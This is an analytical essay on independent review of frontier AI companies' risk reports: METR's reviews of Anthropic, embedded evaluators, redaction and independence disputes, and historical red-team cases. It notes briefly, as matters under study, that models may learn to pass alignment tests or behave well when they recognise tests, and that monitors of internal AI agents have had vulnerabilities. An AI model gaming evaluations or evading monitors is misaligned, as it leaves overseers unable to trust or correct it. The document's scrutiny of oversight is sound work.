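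One of the five employees never gave the reassuring answer. Anthropic had treated the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct result was that fifteen employees put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer. METR had made the same mistake in its March review, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers. It found the error only after Anthropic shared more about the follow-ups, and a reader with only the published report could not have found it.

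One missing answer hardly changes the result, but METR still rated the miscount a significant issue. That seems fair, since the survey was Anthropic's main evidence and the company described its outcome incorrectly.

The wording of the survey may also have influenced people. Its title included the name of the threshold, and employees read in the opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached it. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small number of respondents minor issues. It was more worried that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

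Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before other fields, so it treated AI research as an early warning. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

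In its ratings, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it was "uncertain" whether the lack of full automation was enough to make the risk low. It accepted the conclusion because it had tested the model itself, and because customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion and might have graded some of the issues critical.

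A company deciding whether to release a model cannot use months of uneventful public use as evidence, because the public hasn't used the model yet. METR relied on this kind of evidence in March, when it said it would be less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks. These reviews are therefore better evidence that the release turned out all right than that Anthropic had good grounds for it beforehand. If Anthropic makes the same argument about its next model, the survey might look just as reassuring even if the conclusion is false.

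The review also took seven weeks. That is reasonable for careful work, but too long for the company with the novice trial, which wants to launch next month. Anthropic shared its internal material on 6 March 2026. METR sent back a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it submitted two final versions, one about the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the miscount and mention that the improvements in the question were "modest". METR published both in May.

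### The reviews of autumn 2026

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and was easier to critique piece by piece. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, some with numbered subclaims. The report also includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight. They had only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They judged the report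 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

How long a finding of low risk stays valid depends on why the risk is low. If safeguards are preventing a catastrophe, they may also work on a somewhat more capable model. If the model just isn't capable enough to cause one, the company has to reassess the risk every time it trains a new model, which happens every few months.

Even with this limited access, METR saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But reviewers can't get answers to follow-up questions from a single document. If the report had contained another miscounted survey, they would probably have had to take the count on trust.

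METR was also not confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk. This makes its repeated agreement with Anthropic hard to interpret, because one would expect five favourable conclusions if the risk was low each time, but also if the reviewers couldn't recognise a high risk. Anthropic could test this by planting a serious error in a practice report and seeing whether METR found it.

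METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would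 have been more informative than "less than two". A fact-checker would have passed Anthropic's public sentence, since 1.97 is less than 2, and only someone who knew the figure could see that the sentence was misleading.

METR published its own estimate the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

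They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main evidence was that an index combining many test scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

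When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help, and AI multiplied that speed by about 1.7. Whether a company has passed "a factor of two" can therefore depend on whether the phrase refers to all its progress or only to AI's contribution. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

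The assessment supports an objection that METR raised in May, when Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. By October, AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, yet Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, probably in large part because of AI.

### Reviews that do not start from the company's argument

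A reviewer who grades a company's claims may overlook a danger that the company never mentioned. METR avoided this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' full chains of thought. Each company also supplied unpublished information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

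METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which unpublished facts it could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve, though any of them could have withdrawn quietly before agreeing to disclose anything. METR sorted the evidence by whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

The study covered a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR wants to repeat it regularly. Regular reviews have an advantage over reviewing each model at its launch, because a company may use a model internally before selling it, or never sell it at all. However, a general assessment may be less useful to the company than a marked-up argument. For example, Anthropic could correct the miscounted survey at once because METR had told it exactly which sentence was wrong.

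Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that outsiders can verify much yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned in training to do well on those tests.

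METR's record supports Cotra up to a point. Its reviewers could establish how many employees had answered a question and what training Anthropic had done, but not whether Opus 4.6 behaved well because it recognised the tests. More documents might not have helped, because Anthropic may not know either. A review that leaves such a scientific question open can still be useful, because the company and the review's readers at least learn that the conclusion depends on the answer.

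OpenAI has asked outsiders to review its methods as well as its conclusions. METR first tried its assurance checklist on OpenAI's model GPT-5 in 2025. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR also reviewed OpenAI's methodology for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose files anyone can download. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified the fixes.

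Outsiders can review a method before anyone knows the results, when neither side has a preferred answer to defend and the method is still easy to change. If METR had seen Anthropic's survey before the sixteen employees saw it, Anthropic could have added a box for "less than 1%" in about a minute.

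## Whether a reviewer can be both well informed and independent

METR could have fixed Anthropic's survey before anyone answered it only if Anthropic had chosen to show METR the questions. A company can easily dismiss an outsider who knows little about its work by saying it has evidence the outsider has not seen. But an outsider who has seen the evidence got it from the company, usually promised to keep some of it secret, and will need the company's permission to see more next year.

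Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI company's release plan contains a serious fault. A reviewer who has read only the published summary would find the fault 20% of the time, and one who has the trial data would find it 70% of the time. If the first reviewer reports nothing wrong, the chance of a fault falls from 30% to about 26%. If the second does, it falls to about 11%. But suppose the second reviewer hopes for another invitation and keeps quiet about half the faults he finds. His clean report then lowers the chance only to about 22%, which loses more than half the benefit of showing him the data. Readers can't observe how often a reviewer keeps quiet, so they have to guess from who he is and what he agreed to.

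### The sceptics' case

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with nearly the same access as employees, work inside the company. He named METR as an example and compared the role to that of the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) asks *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers with a flat no.

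Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to turn down the audit. A bank supervisor works for the government and can get people into serious legal trouble, whereas METR's evaluators would be checking the work of their friends, or of their boss's friends.

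The essay also objects to METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which those companies sell the use of their models. Gyges values these tokens at millions of dollars. Gyges also notes that Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for the research centre that METR split off from. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

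METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, which employs thousands of people. Gyges says METR had about 35 employees, only a few of whom evaluated models. Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and METR's staff know it. Gyges would have preferred a contract that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

Gyges calls this last objection the least important, but it seems the hardest to answer, because even if METR moved to another building, hired more people and paid for its tokens, Anthropic could still ask it to leave.

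The objection about staff is weaker for some kinds of work than for others. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website, and it announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its November assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time. That much time can be enough to critique a written argument in detail, but it is far too little to check that thousands of employees are following the safety rules, which Amodei also wanted embedded evaluators to do.

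METR replies that it is funded by donations and will not accept any that come from employees of the leading AI companies or are made at their direction. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Its tokens come from several companies, which makes it less dependent on any one of them but no less dependent on the industry. These rules still allow donations from outside investors who would profit if Anthropic did well, so they only partly answer Gyges's objection.

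Gyges also thinks Amodei's proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The essay gives good reasons to think METR is a poor substitute for a bank supervisor, but it doesn't show that Anthropic chose METR because it is a poor substitute. Few other organisations could have done the work. METR had also been more modest about its role than Amodei was. After early trials with GPT-4 and Claude, it asked people not to think of those models as audited.

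### What METR says about its own independence

Some of the best evidence for the sceptics comes from METR's pilot study of internal AI agents. Companies could withdraw from the study quietly, so a reader can't know whether a fifth company took part for a while and left when it saw where the work was heading.

Companies could also remove or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned such changes only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR openly explained that its work depends on good relationships with them.

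Each of these choices is defensible, and companies would soon refuse to be reviewed by anyone who insisted on publishing every embarrassing detail. But the choices all favour the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It had also acknowledged that the methods it used in its 2025 review of Anthropic would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

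A reviewer can also leave a question unexamined because nobody asked it. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied heavily on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen. In its updated review, METR says it did not consider whether Anthropic was right not to publish that evidence.

### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

If the company has a right to veto a review, it can stop the review from appearing at all. This is worse for readers than a right to redact, which only lets the company remove information before publication, because after a veto they may never learn that a review took place. Redaction does less damage if the reviewer may say that something is missing and whether it mattered. METR set out its approach to this in October 2026, and its later reviews of Anthropic cite that statement as the basis for disclosing redactions.

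On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work inside the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that Anthropic can require redactions only within categories defined in advance, but that Anthropic decides what belongs in them.

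OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Can the company stop publication? | What can the company redact? | Can the reviewer disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
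| METR's pilot with four companies, February–March 2026 | Internal models, their full reasoning and unpublished information | No, but a company could withdraw silently before approving any disclosure | Any unpublished information about itself | Yes, but METR noted only those it judged highly relevant |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Yes | Any part of the review | METR reported that there were none |
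| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, the private risk report and staff interviews | METR had sole control of its conclusions | Any unpublished information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No | Information in categories defined in advance | METR's stated approach calls for this |
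| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Apollo plans two public reports | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions |

The company chose the reviewer in most of these cases, and in the pilot it could decline to take part. METR took no money for its work. In March 2026 METR also discussed Anthropic's redactions to the public version of its sabotage report, which gave readers some check on what the company had redacted as well as on its argument.

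A right to edit the text can matter as much as a veto. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR signed off on the result. METR (2026) published the summary on 9 November with a note explaining this process. Four days earlier, it had published its own assessment of an early version of the same model, under the name "Model 3 Early". The summary refers readers to that assessment for METR's broader view, because METR had seen much more internal information by the time of the assessment.

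Anthropic has another embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose independence is easier to question. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That is about fourteen times the sum METR had just raised. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

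Anthropic agreed that the money should come from a shared fund or a government, but said no such funding existed yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed the qualities an evaluator needs, including financial and operational independence from the company under review. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees. But it also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and a damning report on a model its clients rely on would be awkward for both firms.

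### OpenAI's narrower offer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the four November agreements and thinks OpenAI picked good assessors. But he argues that the terms fall short of the pledge, because OpenAI gives each assessor what a particular evaluation needs, while an employee can come across another project, hear that something went wrong there and ask about it.

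METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It may set its own priorities, examine versions of the model saved during the run and search for problems that OpenAI's monitors missed. But if the most worrying behaviour appeared in a smaller run, METR would have no right under this agreement to examine it. Narrow access is still useful because it gives the assessor a definite question to answer. Apollo, for example, will test four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use.

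Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this weakens Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but employees often know things that nobody has written down, and talking to them is one of the main reasons for a reviewer to work on site.

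Another assessor, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer, and will publish some of what it learns. This hardly looks like outside review, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. It may make the models safer, but it gives the public little help in deciding whether to believe OpenAI.

OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House accord on superintelligence, and did not mention Altman's. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to something closer to what Altman promised.

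### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's November assessment is the best test so far of whether a reviewer can have both access and independence. Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than it had expected, although the company could refuse individual requests. METR chose its own methods and was free to publish its main conclusions.

But Anthropic's redactions covered most of the best evidence for them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. According to Brinsa, METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

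This matters more because the hidden evidence had no obvious meaning. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its own team, which had seen all of it, did not agree unanimously on the main conclusion. Readers therefore have good reason to want to see the evidence themselves.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and added that the information was commercially sensitive. The first reason has some force even for someone who does not care about Anthropic's profits, because if AI is advancing dangerously fast, it would be unwise to publish instructions for making it advance faster.

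Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, refusing to give the committee either the full report or the missing information. White conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

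A parliamentary committee does not train AI models, so the danger is that the material would leak. That is a good reason not to email the full report to a dozen politicians, but a weaker reason to refuse all confidential access. Anthropic could have offered to let one or two experts chosen by the committee read the evidence in its London office, but White's letter made no such offer.

The episode is also a milder test of METR's independence than it first appears. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and pointed out that Amodei had called in September for slower development. A finding that AI is speeding up research supports Amodei's case. METR also published a less welcome criticism, that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, which suggests METR does not avoid all conflict. But METR has never told Anthropic that its overall risk was too high,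 so nobody knows how the company would react.

### Letting other people judge the evaluators

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, thinks reviewers should aim to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra calls this evidence transparency. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions, because they could assess the evidence themselves.

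Cotra gives three reasons. Companies could learn about each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which competition and the law rarely let them do in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going fast, could join the debate. Finally, other people could judge the reviewers. If a reviewer spends months inside a company and then gives only a one-line verdict, nobody can tell whether the review was done well, and a company can hire a reviewer who is too friendly. Reviewers who have to show their evidence will find it harder to do lazy work or go easy on the company.

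This answers Gyges better than any rule about friendships could, because a reader who can check the reasoning does not need to know who the reviewer's friends are. But it works only for published evidence, and a biased reviewer could still choose what to investigate and what to leave out.

Companies reply that they can't publish everything. Anthropic argues that some of its information would help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra accepts that reviewers will have to work around trade secrets. Even METR explained its methods but left out its prompts and code when it reported on its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

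The two sides are closer on some subjects than on others. If METR finds a weakness in how a company monitors its AI agents, other companies can use the details to fix their own monitors once the first company has repaired the fault. Cotra wants companies to copy each other, and in this case the public should want that too. But Anthropic says it fears the same copying when the evidence is about how to train models faster. The November assessment was therefore an unusually hard case for evidence transparency, and a company that redacted as heavily in a report on its monitoring would need a stronger justification.

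Outsiders cannot always repeat a test, even when the evidence from it is published. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has pointed out that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies guard these weights closely. She also said that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare even when published.

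### Duties and pledges

Most of these arrangements depend on voluntary promises. Under the White House accord, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and both Anthropic and OpenAI cite the accord when they describe their programmes. Altman and Amodei promised more in September, but those promises were also voluntary. Anthropic acknowledged that month that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

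California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of advanced AI models to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to involve any, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none.

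The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and to reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluation. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps them show that they comply with the Act, commit to bringing in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone suitable.

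The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. This comes closest to what Gyges calls for, because the company doesn't choose the experts and has no right to send them away. However, the Commission may use this power only in particular circumstances, not as a routine inspection before every release.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills to regulate the most advanced models, so American federal law still gave outside reviewers no right of entry. In the letter to the British committee, White referred to legislation Amodei had proposed and said Anthropic was already taking voluntary steps in that direction. Anthropic had also set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

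### What would settle the dispute

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether reviewers become more honest when the company they review no longer picks and pays them. Their experiment, published in 2013, was on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the experimenters assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

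A shared fund could assign reviewers to AI companies in the same way, although an AI company's safety argument is harder to check than the smoke from a chimney, and METR does not take fees. Reviewing five companies four times a year would produce forty reviews in two years. The companies could choose the reviewers for half of these, and the fund could assign them for the rest. Forty reviews would be enough to detect only a large difference in how many serious faults the two groups of reviewers report, but Gyges predicts a large difference.

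An easier test would measure how much reviewers soften their findings. METR could give a third party its first draft before the company saw it, along with a list of every request for information the company had refused. The third party would compare the draft with the published review and report how many criticisms had been removed and why. Some would have been removed because they were wrong. If many had been removed only because they were unflattering, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

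A small panel, chosen by a government and bound to secrecy, could check a company's redactions in a similar way by reading thirty of them picked at random. If it found all thirty justified, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the company's redactions were unjustified. The panel could also say whether the hidden evidence supported the reviewer's conclusion. Anthropic could allow this for the November assessment without publishing any secrets.

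The hardest test of an embedded evaluator's independence will come when the evaluator concludes, a few weeks before an important launch, that a company's risk is too high. People could then see whether the full conclusion appears on time and whether the evaluator is still embedded there three months later.

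## When criticism changes the decision

An embedded evaluator could publish a damning conclusion on time, keep her position for another year and still not affect the launch. To learn whether criticism mattered, one has to look at what the people in charge did after they heard it.

Suppose the reviewers tell the AI company that experienced users may get dangerous help from its model. The company might change the plan by adding strict safeguards or paying for the two-week test. It might keep the plan and give a reason, such as customer records that show very few experienced users. It might thank the reviewers and release the model without answering them. Or it might follow their advice, lose six months of sales, and then discover that experienced users get no more help from the model than the novices did.

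Changing a plan doesn't always improve it, and a company that gives its reasons and goes ahead may be right. Ignoring a criticism does no harm if the criticism was wrong, but managers who ignore all criticism can't tell which criticisms are right.

### Central Command's doubts about Afghanistan and Syria

In 2013 planners at US Central Command assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the NATO-led mission ended. They also assumed that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The command's own red team doubted both assumptions. Gerber recounts that the planners acknowledged the alternatives but struggled to act on them. They had no clear way to start a formal contingency plan without an order, they had no incentive to further complicate an already complicated plan, and nobody required them to show the alternatives to the decision-makers.

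The red team's challenge to the assumption that Assad would fall soon looks very good in hindsight, since he stayed in power for more than eleven years afterward, until December 2024. The challenge on Afghanistan is harder to judge. The red team had argued, cautiously, that Afghan forces might not be capable. Those forces collapsed eight years later, while American troops were leaving under a 2020 deal with the Taliban, who took Kabul in August 2021. Gerber gives only these two examples, and the team presumably challenged other assumptions that turned out to be sound.

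The planners listened, agreed that the red team might be right, and carried on as before, which is probably the most common way to ignore a critic. If they had owed the team a written reply, someone would have had to explain why they were not planning for Assad's survival, which would have been awkward.

Gerber also wants planners to track their core assumptions and audit them every time they update a plan. Repeated audits might have helped more than a single reply. A planner could have given decent reasons in 2013 for expecting Assad to fall, but the same reasons would have looked weaker in 2014 and weaker still in 2015.

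### Israel's official critic and the attack of October 2023

Israel gave its devil's advocate office much better access. Kuperwasser wrote in 2007 that the office, created after the 1973 war, sent its papers straight to the head of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers. The office also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that hardly anyone in the defence establishment expected.

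On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies attacked Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took around 250 hostages. Until that morning Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Hamas was unwilling to risk a full-scale war. Israeli journalists later reported that the head of the devil's advocate office had warned more than once in the weeks before the attack that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. The official assessment did not change. As far as those reports show, the warnings gave no date and did not describe thousands of people breaking through the border fence.

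An analyst who had not been appointed as a critic also failed to persuade. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the *New York Times* in November 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's roughly forty-page attack plan more than a year before Hamas carried it out. In July 2023, a signals intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but thought the scenario was unrealistic. Nemeth's theory about role-playing critics cannot explain this, because the analyst believed her own warning and had strong evidence for it.

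A permanent critic's papers are hard for their readers to judge, so the commanders were not necessarily foolish. Suppose an attack on this scale comes once in fifty years, or in one quarter out of 200. Suppose also that the office warns before every such attack and in a tenth of the other quarters. A warning then raises the chance of an attack in that quarter from 0.5% to about 5%. A general who reads it and still expects no attack will be right about 19 times out of 20.

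At 5%, though, posting more soldiers near the fence over a holiday weekend would have been well worth it, so the commanders could have acted on the warning without believing it. A duty to reply should therefore require planners to say what they will do in case the critic is right, as well as whether they agree. "We think Hamas is deterred" would have explained why the commanders disagreed, but not what they would do if they were wrong.

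### Team B and the Soviet threat

In 1976 American officials gave outside critics a great deal of influence, and much of what the critics said was wrong. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers thought the intelligence agencies' annual estimates of Soviet nuclear forces understated the threat. It had some reason to, because the agencies had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the 1960s. The board asked for a competing assessment. Colby, then director of central intelligence, refused in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it in May 1976.

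Three panels of outsiders, known as Team B, saw the same secret evidence as the government's analysts. Two examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet air defences against low-flying aircraft. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined what the Soviet leaders wanted. It concluded that they were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the intelligence agencies of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an opponent thinks as you do.

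That was a fair challenge to a key assumption, and Pipes's defenders still think he was right about Soviet military doctrine. But many of the panel's claims about weapons were far too high. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235. The panel also treated missing evidence as a sign of successful hiding, which can support almost any conclusion. For example, it found no evidence of a working Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway.

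Such errors were likely because the panel's members were chosen for already taking a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. A Senate committee complained in 1978 that they represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. Bush could have invited another panel that thought the agencies were too pessimistic, given it the same evidence and compared the two sets of objections. With only one panel, any change in the estimate was likely to be in the direction the panel's sponsors wanted.

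Team B's influence is less clear. The official estimate of December 1976 was gloomier than earlier ones, but its writers also had new evidence, and participants have disagreed ever since about whether the outsiders caused the change. Jimmy Carter became president a month later and did not adopt the panel's view. Some of its members gained influence under Ronald Reagan in the 1980s, when military spending was already rising. The criticism seems to have contributed to a mistake, but the size of that mistake is uncertain.

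### Red teams after the pandemic

Before 2020 the British government's main pandemic plan assumed that the next pandemic would be influenza. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (July 2024), which examined the country's preparations, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, recommended the regular use of red teams. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, these would be outsiders who "scrutinise and challenge the principles, evidence, policies and advice" behind emergency planning. An outsider reading the old plan might well have asked what would happen if the disease was not flu.

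Officials had already tested their plans in October 2016 with Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of a flu pandemic, and had drawn 22 lessons from it. By June 2020, several months into a real pandemic, they had finished acting on eight. Because Cygnus simulated flu, it could not test the plan's assumption that the pandemic would be influenza, but it did show that social care would struggle. The government had at least as much trouble acting on criticism as obtaining it, and might have been just as slow to act on a red team's findings.

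The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* records that Hallett gave the governments of the United Kingdom six months to respond. She commented on their answers on 17 January 2025. The UK government answered the recommendation on red teams separately from the others. In its reply to the inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, it promised to track its commitments on a dashboard. These are improvements on the treatment of the Cygnus lessons, because a minister who has publicly promised to do something by a certain date is easier to question about it.

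In autumn 2025 the government also ran Exercise Pegasus, a large national pandemic exercise. It tested how well people could carry out their plans, but as in a wargame, participants mostly had to accept the plans' premises. Neither a formal response nor an exercise shows that outsiders have changed an emergency plan. Evidence of such a change would include the name of the plan, the assumption a red team challenged, and the officials' answer.

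### What bank regulators mean by effective challenge

American bank regulators have tried to define what makes a critic able to change a decision. Banks use mathematical models to predict, for example, how many borrowers will default, and a bad model can lose a bank a lot of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve told banks they needed "effective challenge" of their models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It added that effective challenge "depends on a combination of incentives, competence, and influence".

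Reviewers need the right incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the trading desk's profits has little incentive to find fault with the desk's model. A reviewer who cannot follow the mathematics will miss the faults. If a reviewer finds them but reports to a junior manager, the bank may use the model anyway. Central Command's red team had competence and probably decent incentives, but very little influence. Team B had influence and competence, but its members had a strong incentive to confirm what they had been saying for years.

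In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's model review group approved a new model for measuring risk at a trading office in London. The model roughly halved the measured risk. It depended on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and one of them contained a formula error. The office lost more than $6 billion that year. The bank's own investigation found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the traders wanted a quick answer, and may have been more willing to overlook flaws as a result.

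The 2011 text no longer applies. Regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026, and *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, formally rescinds it. The current text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the term "effective challenge" but calls for people with appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

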